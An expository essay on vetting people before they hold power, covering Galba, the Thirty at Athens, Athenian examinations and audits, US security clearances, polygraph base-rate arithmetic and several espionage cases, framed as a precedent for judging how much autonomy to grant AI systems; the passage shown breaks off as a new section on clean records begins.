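# Vetting people for power they do not yet hold, and its use as a precedent for AI systems

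## What it means to judge someone for a power they do not hold

Vetting means examining a person's record, associations and state of mind before granting that person a role, access or office. Governments vet the officials who will read state secrets and the crews who will handle nuclear weapons, and parties, parliaments and voters do something looser when they choose a head of state. The people deciding must predict how a candidate will behave in the new role using only evidence from smaller roles, where the candidate could do less damage and usually had someone to answer to. Developers of artificial intelligence now face the same problem, because they must decide how much a system may do without human approval before anyone has seen it act with that freedom.

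### Galba's career and Galba's reign

Servius Galba became emperor of Rome in 68 CE, after the fall of Nero. He was past seventy and had a long record of public service. Tacitus writes in the *Histories* (available in English from Project Gutenberg) that Galba served with distinction in Germany in his youth, governed Africa wisely, and later governed in Spain with the same fairness. A second Latin account, in the Dickinson College Commentaries, adds that Galba was often consul and frequently commanded in very serious wars.

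Galba was emperor for only seven months. He kept postponing the bounty the palace guard expected, alienated the marines by slaughtering some of their comrades as he entered the city, and did not control the men around him. Otho, who had hoped Galba would adopt him as heir, bribed members of the guard, and soldiers cut Galba's throat in the Forum. Tacitus wrote of him that "had he never been emperor, no one would have doubted his ability to reign."

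Tacitus's explanation of the famous line is more useful than the line itself. Galba's noble birth and the dangers of the age disguised his apathy, which people took for prudence. Under Nero, Tacitus remarks in another work, the wisest man was the one who did least. A prudent governor and a lazy one therefore had reason to behave in much the same way, and no one could have told from ten more years of the same record which of the two Galba was.

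Tacitus wrote decades after Galba's reign and knew how it ended, which makes early signs of failure easy to find. The two accounts also disagree about the fault. Tacitus blames apathy and a blindness to dishonest friends, while the other writer thinks Galba was too severe. Nor can we learn from one reign how often a good record is misleading. By contrast, Vespasian, who emerged from the same civil war as emperor, had a doubtful reputation beforehand, and Tacitus calls him the first emperor who ever changed for the better.

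"Office will show the man" is a maxim of Bias of Priene, one of the Seven Sages of early Greece. Aristotle quotes it with approval in the fifth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. WIST, an online collection of quotations, gives the Greek and ten translations of the passage. Aristotle reasons that many people can act well in their own affairs but not in their dealings with others, and that someone who holds office necessarily deals with others. On this view, people's conduct in private life doesn't show how they would act in office.

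By that standard Galba should have been a safe choice, since he had already governed other people on a large scale and had done it well. His case is harder than the one Aristotle had in mind, because the difference that mattered was between a high office and the highest one. As governor of Spain, Galba still had an emperor above him.

### Dispositions and the conditions that bring them out

A disposition, as philosophers use the word, is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, even if those conditions never arise. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. Suppose two cashiers work in a shop whose owner counts the till every night. One would never steal, while the other would steal on the first night the owner forgot to count. Because the owner never forgets, the two cashiers have identical records despite their different dispositions.

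Someone vetting a candidate wants to know the candidate's dispositions but has to infer them from conduct. Past conduct is good evidence of what a person will do in similar conditions, but it becomes weaker evidence the more the conditions differ. For a disposition to do harm, the relevant conditions are usually an opportunity, something to gain, and a belief that punishment is unlikely, though strain or fear can also matter. If the candidate has never faced such conditions, an examiner can reason from the closest situation in the candidate's past, or try to create the conditions on a small scale and watch what the candidate does.

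Great power makes both methods difficult. It makes new acts possible, so the candidate's past contains no instance of doing them or declining to. It also weakens punishment, since the people who would normally investigate and punish the candidate may now be subordinates. A trial run is often unsafe or impossible, because someone given supreme command for a month may refuse to give it back.

In 404 BCE, after Athens lost the Peloponnesian War, the Spartan commander Lysander forced the city to accept a board of thirty men as its government. The *Athenian Constitution*, attributed to Aristotle but possibly written by a pupil, divides the rule of the Thirty into two phases. At first they behaved with moderation, claimed to be restoring the ancestral constitution, and got rid of the accusers who made a living from prosecutions. Athenians were pleased and thought their motives excellent. In this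 phase the Thirty also abolished the supreme power of the law courts. Once they had a firmer hold on the city, they began killing people who were eminent for wealth, birth or character, and in a short time they had put at least fifteen hundred to death.

Even a person's conduct in office can mislead observers if that person does not yet feel secure there. Someone watching the Thirty in their first weeks would have had real evidence from the job itself and drawn the wrong conclusion. By the time better evidence arrived, the courts could no longer act on it, and exiles had to return by force to remove the Thirty. Aristotle says their early moderation was a pretence. Some of them may also have meant it and changed once they were secure, and historians and psychologists still dispute whether power corrupts people or only reveals what they were already like. Either way, citizens choosing beforehand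 had the same practical difficulty in judging how the Thirty would behave once secure.

### Able, steady, and safe with the office

People who ask whether a candidate is "fit" or "trustworthy" often run together three questions that call for different evidence.

Galba's failure was mainly one of ability. Tacitus's phrase, *capax imperii*, means "capable of rule", and he describes a man who did not covet other people's money and was tight-fisted with the state's. Galba is a poor example of an honest man whom power made wicked, although writers sometimes use him that way. Ability is the easiest of the three qualities to test in lesser roles, because candidates have good reason to show it. The remaining risk is that the larger job needs a skill that the smaller one did not, such as restraining one's friends when they are running an empire.

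An examiner needs to know whether a person is steady, because someone able and well-meaning may still act quite differently when exhausted, ill, frightened or in debt. Tacitus gives the example of Titus Vinius, Galba's closest adviser. As a young officer, Vinius went to prison over an affair with his general's wife in the general's own headquarters. He was later suspected of stealing a gold cup from the emperor Claudius's dinner table. Then he governed southern Gaul strictly and honestly. Tacitus judged him a man "with great power for good or for evil, according to his mood". An examiner would pass or fail him depending on whether they happened to look at his years in Gaul or at the dinner party. Steadiness can also lapse after a sound appointment, which is why certifying nuclear crews involves watching them as well as examining them.

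The question about the Thirty was whether they would abuse the office, and a person's record helps less with this question than with the others. The disposition to abuse an office may not show until the person holds it, and a candidate who has that disposition has a motive to hide it. A good answer to one of the other questions does not settle this one, though it can easily seem to. A general who has proved brilliant at command may still refuse to give the army back.

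### How Athens examined, watched and audited its officials

Classical Athens separated these questions more sharply than most modern states do. For routine posts, the Athenians made little attempt to select for ability and drew lots. They held elections only where they thought skill mattered, which meant for generals and other military officers and for a few civil posts, such as the military treasurer and the superintendent of springs. A man could serve as general any number of times but could hold a civil office only once, except for membership of the Council of Five Hundred, which he could hold twice. The Athenians put a great deal of work into checking officials' honesty before, during and after their time in office.

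Athenians examined magistrates before they took office, in a procedure called the dokimasia. Gagliardi notes in *Athenian Dokimasiai* that it covered every magistrate, whether chosen by lot or by vote, and that versions of it applied to ambassadors, priests, newly enfranchised citizens and others. Aristotle gives the questions for the nine archons, the city's senior magistrates. Who is your father, and from which district? Who are your mother and your grandfathers? Where are your shrines of Apollo and Zeus, and where is your family tomb? Do you treat your parents well? Do you pay your taxes? (David Phillips's translation has "Do you perform the sacrifices?" here.) Have you served on the campaigns required of you? The candidate produced witnesses to his answers, and the examiner then asked whether anyone present wished to accuse him. If someone did, the accuser spoke and the candidate replied.

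The questions established that the man was a citizen by descent and had met his existing obligations to his parents, the gods and the army. They did not address whether he could do the job. The inference is that a man who has kept small duties will keep large ones. That is a reasonable guess, and much modern vetting, including security clearance investigations, still depends on some version of it.

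The Athenians evidently did not think the procedure foolproof, because they kept changing it. The Council's rejection of an archon was once final, but later he could appeal to a court. When no accuser came forward in court, a single juror used to cast the vote. By Aristotle's time all the jurors had to vote, so that an unprincipled candidate who had got rid of his accusers might still be rejected. Both reforms moved the decision towards larger groups, and Aristotle approved of that tendency in general because he thought small groups were easier to corrupt than large ones.

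Once magistrates took office, the Athenian Assembly voted roughly every five weeks, in each of the year's ten prytanies, on whether they were doing their duty and should continue. A general who lost the vote went before a court. The jurors fixed a penalty if they convicted him, and he resumed his command if they acquitted him. Ten auditors, whom the Council drew by lot from its own members, also checked the magistrates' accounts in every prytany, and any private citizen could charge an official with breaking the law.

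Every official faced a reckoning, the euthynai, at the end of his term. He handed his accounts to a board of auditors, who brought him before a jury. If convicted of embezzlement or taking bribes, he paid ten times the sum. For lesser misconduct he paid the assessed amount, doubled if he was late. He could still be charged after passing the audit. For three more days, an examiner from each tribe sat in public during market hours, and anyone could hand him a written charge on a whitened tablet, which might send the former official back to court.

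Aristotle does not say why officials who had already passed an examination also had to be audited, but the offences he lists suggest a reason. A man cannot embezzle public money until he has charge of some, and few people will bribe a citizen who has nothing to decide. The dokimasia took place before a candidate had these opportunities, so it could not detect such offences. The audit examined how he had behaved once he held power, which the earlier examiners could only guess. It probably also discouraged theft, since an official who knew he faced a tenfold penalty had less to gain by stealing.

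An audit could also supply evidence for the next appointment. Rhinon served on the board of ten that negotiated the peace after the Thirty fell. He took up his post under an oligarchy and submitted his accounts to a restored democracy full of men who had fought against his side. Nobody from either party brought a complaint, and the Athenians promptly elected him general because of this.

The arrangement had limits that matter for the cases modern institutions worry about most. An audit restrains only someone who expects to step down and face it. The Thirty had disabled the courts, and nobody audited a Roman emperor. The Athenian penalties also suited only damage that money could repair. A treasurer can repay stolen silver ten times over, but no payment recovers a secret that a foreign government has read or undoes a nuclear launch. As power grows larger and harder to take back, watching and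 auditing become much less useful, and institutions have to rely more on the examination beforehand, when the examiner knows least.

### Counting the mistakes

We therefore need to know how accurate the examination is. In a hypothetical group of a hundred candidates for a post, ten would abuse it. The examiners reject six of those ten, and also eight of the ninety who would have served honestly.

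The base rate is the share of the group that has the trait before anyone is tested, here ten in a hundred. The four false negatives are untrustworthy people whom the examiners pass, and the eight false positives are trustworthy people whom they reject. The terms come from medicine, where a "positive" result means that the doctor has found signs of the disease. If Galba's contemporaries were testing for unfitness to rule, he was a false negative. Vespasian would have been a false positive if anyone had rejected him because of his reputation.

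Stricter examiners would let through fewer than four abusers but turn away more than eight honest people, and more lenient examiners would do the reverse. Which error is worse depends on how much harm each does. Rejecting a decent candidate for market commissioner does Athens very little harm if another citizen can do the work. Rejecting a decent candidate does more harm when only a few people can do the job.

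Predictive validity measures how strongly the result of an examination taken before appointment correlates with conduct afterwards. Statisticians usually express it as a number, where zero means the examination gives no guide to later conduct and one means it sorts people perfectly. For the hundred candidates it is about 0.44. The examiners do much better than chance, but they still pass four of the ten people they most wanted to stop.

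That calculation is possible only because we assumed what all hundred candidates would have done. Real examiners never find out what the people they rejected would have done. They may eventually catch some of the four who wrongly passed, but the eight honest candidates they rejected never get to prove themselves in the post. Sometimes even the people who pass have no record to judge. When Galba adopted a young nobleman, Piso, as his heir, onlookers studied Piso's face for signs of how he would rule. Tacitus reports in *Histories* that Piso showed neither alarm nor excessive joy, and seemed to have "the power rather than the wish to rule", but Otho's men killed him within the week, before he could rule.

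## Disqualification: how security clearances sort applicants

A security clearance is a government's decision that someone may see classified information. Officials in the United States decide mainly by looking for reasons to refuse. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire, investigators check the answers, and an adjudicator compares the results with a list of thirteen concerns. Most of these concerns, like the questions the Athenians put to their archons, are about how a person has handled ordinary obligations: paying debts, obeying laws, following rules at work and answering forms honestly.

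A 1953 executive order listed facts that would raise doubts about a person, and officials took the absence of those facts as proof of fitness. A 1995 order raised the formal standard by requiring evidence of ten positive qualities, including loyalty, honesty, discretion and sound judgment. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets clearance policy, observed in its synthesis of a 2009 review that officials can directly verify only one of the ten, United States citizenship. They have to infer the other nine from conduct. The adjudicative guidelines, which date from 1997, specify which conduct to examine, and they kept the older method of searching for grounds to exclude applicants.

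### From questionnaire to decision

Applicants first fill in Standard Form 86, whose 29 sections cover past addresses, jobs, military service, relatives, foreign contacts and travel, mental health, police record, drugs, alcohol, finances, misuse of computers and membership of violent or subversive groups. The form also tests candour, since a deliberate lie on it is a crime and a ground for refusal. ClearanceJobs reports that when officials refused applicants over drugs in 2025, it was usually because they had hidden their drug use or said they meant to continue it.

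Investigators then compare the answers with police, court and credit records, and for higher clearances they interview the applicant and people who know them. Some agencies add a polygraph test. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts these investigations for most of the federal government. According to Biometric Update, it carried out 2.7 million investigations and made 668,000 adjudicative decisions in one recent year.

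The adjudicator works from the resulting file. The thirteen headings, as Miller (2018), in *Data Analysis of Security Clearance Appeal Decisions*, describes them, are these:

| Guideline | What counts against the applicant |
|---|---|
| A. Allegiance to the United States | Taking part in or supporting acts against the country |
| B. Foreign influence | Foreign contacts or property that could divide loyalty |
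| C. Foreign preference | Preferring another country to the United States |
| D. Sexual behavior | Conduct that is criminal, reckless or open to blackmail |
| E. Personal conduct | Dishonesty, poor judgment, unwillingness to follow rules |
| F. Financial considerations | Living beyond one's means, unpaid debts |
| G. Alcohol consumption | Excessive drinking |
| H. Drug involvement | Illegal drug use, misuse of medicines |
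| I. Psychological conditions | Conditions that impair judgment or reliability |
| J. Criminal conduct | Crimes, including minor ones, and some military discharges |
| K. Handling protected information | Breaking the rules for keeping secrets |
| L. Outside activities | Other work that conflicts with security duties |
| M. Use of information technology | Breaking the rules for computer systems |

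Adjudicators can still clear an applicant who has a mark against them under one of these headings. They apply the "whole person" concept, weighing favourable as well as unfavourable information. They consider how serious the conduct was, how long ago and how often it happened, how old the person was, whether the person acted voluntarily and why, what has changed since, whether someone could use it as blackmail, and how likely it is to happen again. An applicant who smoked cannabis at seventeen and stopped will usually pass. But the rules tell adjudicators to resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security. For five of the headings, including money, alcohol and drugs, DCSA can also grant a clearance with conditions.

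If the adjudicator intends to refuse, the applicant receives a written statement of reasons and has a short time to answer it, often twenty days. An employee of a defence contractor can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, and can argue there that the facts are wrong or no longer matter. Either side can take the result to an appeal board. The office publishes each decision with names removed, and Miller collected more than 20,000 decisions from 1996 to 2016.

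### Checking people who already have access

Until recently, officials reinvestigated clearance holders every five or ten years, depending on the level. A person could go bankrupt in the first year and not be asked about it until the fifth. Continuous vetting replaces that cycle with automated searches of criminal, financial and other records. A match produces an alert, and an analyst decides whether it concerns the right person and whether it matters.

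The change is part of Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform that began in 2018. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *PV Admin Transition Report* (2025), agencies had enrolled the whole national security workforce in continuous vetting. At the end of June 2026, DCSA stopped offering the old periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) puts enrolment at 78 percent of everyone the government plans to cover, including people in public trust positions that involve no secrets. Enrolment in that last group doubled in nine months, from 27 to 54 percent, though agencies were supposed to finish enrolling it by September 2025. The target for the entire workforce is September 2028.

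The council that runs the reform rates its own progress on managing risk as "poor", because improvements to continuous vetting are late. DCSA's backlog of investigations fell from 259,000 to 101,000 in a year and a half, then rose to 121,000 in the spring of 2026, partly because investigators had to follow up alerts. In April the FBI became the first agency to investigate under new standards. A simpler questionnaire is in early use, and a little over 300 forms were collected that quarter. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, noted in February 2026 that the computer system meant to support all this has been in development since 2016. The system still has no reliable schedule, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Warns of Ongoing Schedule Gaps in NBIS Personnel Vetting Program*.

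Continuous vetting makes security clearance a little more like the Athenian system, in which citizens kept checking officials after appointment. Vetters no longer have to predict in 2026 that someone will be deep in debt in 2031, as long as they notice the debt then and act on it. But they can notice only problems that show up in a database.

### How many people officials refuse

The number of people with clearances fell from 5.1 million in 2013 to 4,249,053 by 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*. It had grown to about 5.4 million by October 2022, with roughly 5 million of them in or working for the Defense Department. Jones's *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, a July 2026 compilation of official figures for a recruitment site, attributes the 2022 count to the GAO.

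Nobody publishes a current national refusal rate. The closest figure is a Defense Department total for fiscal 2021, when officials closed 836,461 cases and recorded 1,810 denials or revocations, about one in 460. Jones warns that these cases include people already cleared as well as new applicants, and other kinds of checks as well as clearances, so the figure gives only a rough order of magnitude.

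Older figures for single agencies vary widely. In fiscal 2014 the National Security Agency denied clearances to 9.2 percent of applicants and the FBI to 0.1 percent, though ODNI cautioned, according to the Federation of American Scientists, that agencies count denials differently. The FBI and the State Department, for instance, may reject an applicant during an earlier check of suitability for the job, which isn't recorded as a clearance denial. A low denial rate can therefore mean that most applicants are sound, that another office has already rejected the unsound ones, or that the adjudicators are lenient.

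Among 486 contractors whom the Defense Department refused clearances in 2017, officials cited finances in 378 cases and dishonesty or other personal conduct in 102, with some cases having several grounds. Psychological conditions, which many applicants worry about, are almost never the only reason for refusing or revoking a clearance. Between 2012 and 2018, the department's main adjudication office took about 2.36 million actions and refused or revoked twelve clearances on that ground alone.

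Even these counts may be wrong. GAO reported in December 2025 that more than 60 percent of the clearance data it examined from seven agencies were unreliable. In one case Jones cites from the audit, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency reported 839 Top Secret decisions on contractors in a quarter when its own records showed 142. Without a reliable count of the people it cleared, the government will have trouble finding out how they later behaved.

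### A prediction or a verdict

Suppose one applicant sold documents to a foreign intelligence service ten years ago, and another owes $40,000 on credit cards. An adjudicator may refuse both, but for different kinds of reason. The government can refuse the first applicant because of what he did, under a rule that nobody who has sold secrets will be trusted with more of them, even if psychologists could prove that he would never do it again. Debt is lawful and common, and it matters here only if people in debt are more likely to betray secrets, so refusing the second applicant relies on a prediction that could be mistaken.

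EASI Consult (2009), a firm of organisational psychologists that reviewed the research for ODNI, sorted the conditions in four of the guidelines by what justified them. It called a condition "policy-based" when the act itself was illegal, hostile to the country or similar to a security violation. It called a condition "evidence-based", such as owning a business abroad, when its weight depended on a link between the applicant's history and later conduct. By its count, six of the nine conditions under foreign influence needed support from social science, as did six of ten under foreign preference and three of five under outside activities. Every condition under allegiance had a policy justification, although evidence would also matter for mere sympathy with people who plan harm. These were the consultants' judgments, not those of clearance officials.

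The distinction is useful because verdicts and predictions can be wrong for different reasons. A verdict is wrong if the person did not do what was alleged, or if the rule is unjust. Checking a prediction requires knowing what people with that history go on to do. Most guidelines involve both. Lying on the questionnaire, for example, is something the government may refuse to tolerate, and perhaps also a sign that the person will lie again.

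The Supreme Court has treated the clearance decision as a prediction. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a labourer named Thomas Egan had lost his job at a submarine refit base after the Navy refused him a clearance. He had convictions for assault and for possessing a gun as a felon, and he had left two earlier gun convictions off his form. He asked the board that hears federal employees' appeals to review the refusal, but the Court held that the board had no power to do so. It described a refusal as an attempt to predict whether a person might compromise secrets, possibly under pressure, and not as a judgment of his character. The justices thought that outsiders were badly placed to review such a prediction, and that the president's authority as commander-in-chief gave the executive the final decision unless Congress provided otherwise.

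A federal appeals court extended that reasoning to nuclear work in 2014. Ronnie Foote had applied for a job that required certification under the Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program, which controls access to nuclear devices and materials. He sued under federal employment discrimination law, claiming that a department psychologist had recommended against him because of his race. Kavanaugh (2014) wrote for the court in *Foote v. Moniz* that the certification was the same kind of "attempt to predict" as a clearance, and that the psychologist was one of the people trained and authorised to make it. The suit could not proceed, so no court decided whether the allegation was true.

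The consultants' findings cast doubt on one reason for these rulings. Judges defer to adjudicators partly because adjudicators are supposed to have expertise in prediction, but according to the review, very little research shows that their predictions are accurate. This does not affect the constitutional argument, since a president's authority over secrets does not depend on how well his officials forecast. But an applicant in Foote's position who was wrongly judged a risk could not prove the mistake by doing the job or by going to court.

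### What the 2009 review found

The reviewers sorted research into three levels. Level 1 covered actual security misconduct, from careless handling of documents to espionage. Level 2 covered comparable misbehaviour elsewhere, such as theft or sabotage at work. Level 3 covered less direct evidence, such as whether a personality questionnaire predicts some kind of bad outcome.

The government would most like to have Level 1 evidence, meaning a study that checks whether applicants with problems in their files later broke security rules more often than other applicants did. The consultants reported an "almost complete lack of research on national security behavior itself". On allegiance, they found no study that measured how well an applicant's history predicted later violations or whether a clean history predicted good conduct. In its synthesis, ODNI concluded that it would have to justify the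 guidelines by something other than statistics.

Evidence at levels 2 and 3 gave the guidelines some support. Past crime predicts later rule-breaking in many kinds of workplace. Money trouble precedes white-collar crime, perhaps because debt gives a person a motive, and perhaps also because people who fall into debt tend to be impulsive and careless in other ways. Both reasons could plausibly apply to people who handle secrets. Other inferences have less support. Adjudicators give less weight to an old conviction when the person seems unlikely to reoffend, which assumes that someone unlikely to repeat a crime such as car theft is also unlikely to leak secrets. The reviewers found no study that had tested this assumption.

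Case studies of spies seem like better evidence because they concern espionage itself. The main American series comes from PERSEREC, the Defense Department's centre for research on personnel security, where Katherine Herbig and colleagues have catalogued Americans caught spying since 1947. According to EASI Consult, Herbig's 2008 update showed that 21 percent of those who spied before 1990 had an allegiance to another country or cause, compared with 46 percent of the 37 caught from 1990 to 2007.

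The finding that 46 percent of spies had a foreign attachment is very little help in judging applicants. If 46 percent of the spies' loyal colleagues had one too, it would be useless as a warning sign. Researchers need to compare spies with similar people in similar jobs who did not spy. The consultants knew of only one study that did this, a 2003 dissertation by Thompson, which compared the two groups on drugs, alcohol, money, crime and emotional problems, but not on foreign ties.

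The consultants made one rough comparison. In a sample of 1,084 applicants under investigation, none had a significant allegiance problem, compared with 46 percent of the spies. The consultants said the gap suggests a real difference but does not demonstrate one. They were right to be cautious, because investigators learn far more about a person after an arrest than before a job offer. Herbig's figures do not show which attachments an investigator could have discovered when the future spy first applied, which is what an adjudicator would need to know. The figures are more relevant to people who already have access. A search for signs of disloyalty among clearance holders might have caught up to 46 percent of these spies, but it would also have thrown suspicion on an unknown number of loyal employees. The consultants call such a search "in effect a verdict", since it looks for something the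 person is already doing.

They also set out a theory of when past conduct is a good guide. The theory of planned behaviour, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen proposed in 1991, treats intention as the main cause of behaviour. Past behaviour predicts future behaviour in two situations: when it has become a habit, or when neither the person nor the surroundings have changed. A clearance changes the surroundings, and a thirty-year career usually changes the person too.

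ODNI nevertheless judged the guidelines sound. Its team looked first for statistical support for each indicator, then for support in the experience of security officials, and finally for an argument that the link was self-evident. Experience is useful here, particularly for judging which excuses tend to be true. But adjudicators rarely learn how their decisions turned out, so they have had few chances to find out which of their beliefs are wrong.

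No published study yet seems to show whether clearance decisions are right. The IC Behavioral and Social Sciences Research Group complained in its *Guidelines for Personnel Security Research* (2012) that research in the field varied greatly in scientific quality, and noted that espionage is so rare that a random sample of employees would probably contain too few cases to analyse. Miller's 2018 project used thousands of real decisions to look for factors associated with winning or losing an appeal. This could show how judges decide, but not whether they were right, because the data end with the decision. Agencies may have done better work in secret, but outsiders cannot check it.

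### Ames, Montes and Teixeira

Three well-documented betrayals show different ways a clearance can fail. They are notorious cases, so we can't use them to estimate how often each kind of failure occurs.

Aldrich Ames joined the CIA in 1962 and offered his services to the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985. By then he was in debt, going through an expensive divorce, and about to marry again. The Soviets eventually paid him more than two million dollars, and his information led to the execution of at least ten people who had been helping the United States. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 1994 report on the case describes how the agency kept promoting him to sensitive posts despite his long history of drinking and careless security.

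An examiner in 1962 probably could not have detected a decision that Ames made twenty-three years later, for reasons that did not yet exist. His superiors had better opportunities to catch him once he started spending. In 1989 he paid $540,000 in cash for a house, on a government salary of less than $70,000. Colleagues accepted his story that the money came from his wife's family in Colombia, and he passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. Continuous vetting is designed for people like Ames, and a modern system might well have flagged the house, but somebody would still have had to doubt his explanation.

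Ana Montes was already disloyal when the Defense Intelligence Agency hired her. She opposed American policy in Central America. Cuban intelligence recruited her through a fellow graduate student in 1984, while she had a clerical job at the Justice Department. She visited Cuba secretly in the spring of 1985 and started at the agency that September. For sixteen years she memorised documents at work and typed them up at home, while becoming one of the government's leading analysts on Cuba. FBI agents arrested her in September 2001.

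In this case, the entry examination missed something it could have found. Montes hid the trip, and her political opinions were lawful and widely shared, so they could hardly have disqualified her. She would also have been hard to catch in later checks. She spied out of conviction and took little beyond expenses, so her financial records would have shown no debts or unexplained wealth. A colleague did report his suspicions in 1996. A security officer interviewed her and let the matter drop, but he returned to it four years later when the FBI was looking for an unidentified Cuban agent.

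Officials failed to act on warnings about Jack Teixeira when they gave him a Top Secret clearance. Prosecutors said that his high school had suspended him in 2018 over remarks about weapons, and that the local police had at first refused him a firearms licence because of it. He worked on computer systems at an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts, and from 2022 he posted classified material about the war in Ukraine and other subjects to an online chat group, apparently to impress his friends there.

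The warnings at work were more direct. Supervisors saw him taking notes on classified intelligence in September 2022, told him in October to stop looking into material he had no need for, and caught him viewing it again in January 2023. The Air Force's inspector general found that some people in the unit knew enough to report him to security officials but deliberately did not, partly for fear that those officials would overreact. He kept his access until April, when the FBI arrested him. A more accurate prediction at entry would have helped, but the unit did not need one to act, because it had already seen the violations.

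### When the appointment comes before the vetting

In these three cases nobody had a strong stake in the answer when the vetting began, but a government that has already chosen its candidate does. In December 2024 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced that Peter Mandelson, a former cabinet minister, would be ambassador in Washington. According to a September 2025 letter from the Foreign Office to the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee, the Cabinet Office had looked into Mandelson's background before the announcement, but the security vetting for access to the most sensitive material started only afterwards. The Foreign Office granted the clearance before he took up the post in February 2025.

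Starmer dismissed Mandelson that September, after the press published Mandelson's emails supporting the financier Jeffrey Epstein at the time of Epstein's conviction for sexual offences. The public already knew that the two men were acquainted, but the Foreign Office said the emails showed a deeper friendship than ministers had understood when they appointed Mandelson.

The order of events matters whatever the vetting officers concluded. A refusal in January 2025 would have meant withdrawing an appointment, already announced, to Britain's most important ally within days of a new American president taking office, whereas refusing an ordinary applicant loses the government one employee. Officials who would readily refuse a junior analyst on a doubtful file therefore have a strong reason to look for ways of managing the risk when the candidate is the prime minister's choice. The simple remedy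 is to finish the vetting before announcing the name, though this requires leaders to leave the post empty and keep their choice secret for some weeks.

### The case for vetting without proof of prediction

Defenders of clearances can accept most of this and still think the system worth having. ODNI itself says that adjudicators cannot reasonably be expected to admit only trustworthy people and exclude everyone else, and that compartments, monitoring and counterintelligence have to catch what they miss. Vetting may also deter some people from applying, such as those with serious criminal records or foreign agents who dread the questions, and a study of cleared employees would not detect that effect. An agency also doesn't need a correlation to justify rejecting someone who is currently selling secrets.

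Deterrence of this kind is plausible, but the low failure rate does not demonstrate it, and neither would a fall in applications after the government added a question to the form. The Performance Accountability Council says that many otherwise qualified candidates give up on government work because vetting is slow and burdensome. To show useful deterrence, a researcher would have to find that people who drop out on seeing the form have worse records than those who continue, perhaps by checking both groups against court files.

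Adjudicators' predictions are easier to test against mishandled documents and misused computers than against espionage, because these violations are much more common and agencies record them. Adjudicators differ in strictness, so some applicants pass only because a lenient official got their file. If those applicants later break the rules more often than applicants whom every adjudicator would have passed, the stricter officials are detecting a real difference in risk.

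The Defense Department often lets contractors start work on an interim clearance while investigators finish. Jones notes that of the 486 contractors the department refused in 2017, 165 had held an interim clearance, and 151 of those had problems that they had not disclosed and that the first checks had missed. Comparing how these 165 behaved while they had access with how contractors who started the same way and later passed behaved would provide some of the best evidence available on whether the final decision identifies the right people.

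## What a clean record proves when betrayal is rare

An agency that cleared every applicant without checking would be right about nearly all of them, because hardly anyone with access to secrets sells them. Agencies vet people to find the few who would, and the rarer these people are, the more innocent people an examiner has to accuse to find each one. Their rarity also makes a clean record less informative than it seems, because most applicants were honest before anyone checked.

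Bayes' rule shows how far evidence should change an examiner's mind. The examiner starts with the odds of guilt before the test, then multiplies them by how many times more likely a guilty person is than an innocent one to produce the result.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions, and an examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the science, includes a worked example of screening government staff in which 10 of 10,000 employees are spies. The test in the example has an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfection. The council thought real polygraph screening would do worse. Examiners still have to choose a threshold for how suspicious a chart must look before the person fails.

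| | Spies, strict threshold | Loyal staff, strict threshold | Spies, lenient threshold | Loyal staff, lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 39 |
| Pass | 2 | 8,392 | 8 | 9,951 |

With the strict threshold, the examiners catch eight of the ten spies but fail 1,598 loyal employees, so only about one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. With the lenient threshold, they fail just 39 loyal employees, and about one in 20 of the people who fail is a spy, but eight of the ten spies pass.

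Bayes' rule gives the same answers. Before the test, the odds that a given employee is a spy are 1 to 999. Spies fail the strict test 80 percent of the time and loyal staff 16 percent of the time, so a spy is five times as likely to fail. A failed test therefore raises the odds to 5 to 999, or about 1 to 200. On the lenient test a spy is about fifty times as likely to fail, which raises the odds to about 1 to 20. Failing either test is real evidence, but the odds stay low because so few employees are spies.

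A better test would help less than one might hope. If it still caught eight of the ten spies, it could fail only eight of the 9,990 loyal employees for half of those who failed to be spies. That is an error rate below 0.1 percent, compared with 16 percent for the strict test. The National Research Council calculated how many innocent people a test accuses for each guilty person it identifies, and found that this number depends far more on the base rate than on the test's accuracy or threshold.

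A detective may therefore be right that the polygraph works on criminal suspects but wrong to recommend it for screening a laboratory's staff. If 5,000 of 10,000 suspects were guilty, 83 to 98 percent of those who failed the same test would be guilty, depending on the threshold.

Passing the test is even weaker evidence than failing it. A pass at the lenient threshold lowers an employee's chance of being a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245. Yet the council found that many security officials believed someone who passes is "cleared", which it considered dangerous because those officials may relax their other precautions. Some agencies did seem to use lenient thresholds. In one set of polygraph examinations, the Defense Department reported that 290 of 8,784 people, about 3 percent, gave significant responses or useful information. The council inferred that most major spies who took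 such a test would pass, and the spy Aldrich Ames did pass polygraph tests twice.

All these figures overstate the polygraph's accuracy in screening. The council drew its accuracy estimates from 57 studies, typically of mock crimes, in which the examiner could ask about a specific event. An examiner screening staff has to ask vaguer questions, such as whether they have ever revealed secrets to an unauthorised person, and honest people may not be sure of the answer. A trained spy may also know how to alter the responses the machine records.

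The council concluded that agencies should not rely on the polygraph to screen employees, although it might deter some spies and draw confessions from others. If agencies did use it, a failed test should lead only to further investigation. Doctors often screen patients this way, with a cheap test first and a more accurate one for anybody who tests positive, but the council knew of no more accurate second test for spying. The Department of Energy later cut its polygraph screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people means accusing fewer loyal employees, but each loyal employee who is still tested is as likely to fail as before.

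### Fifty clean tests

People who choose a general or a minister usually have no test as formal as a polygraph. They have the candidate's career, which includes many occasions when an untrustworthy person might have misbehaved and this candidate did not. The same rule shows how much that should reassure them.

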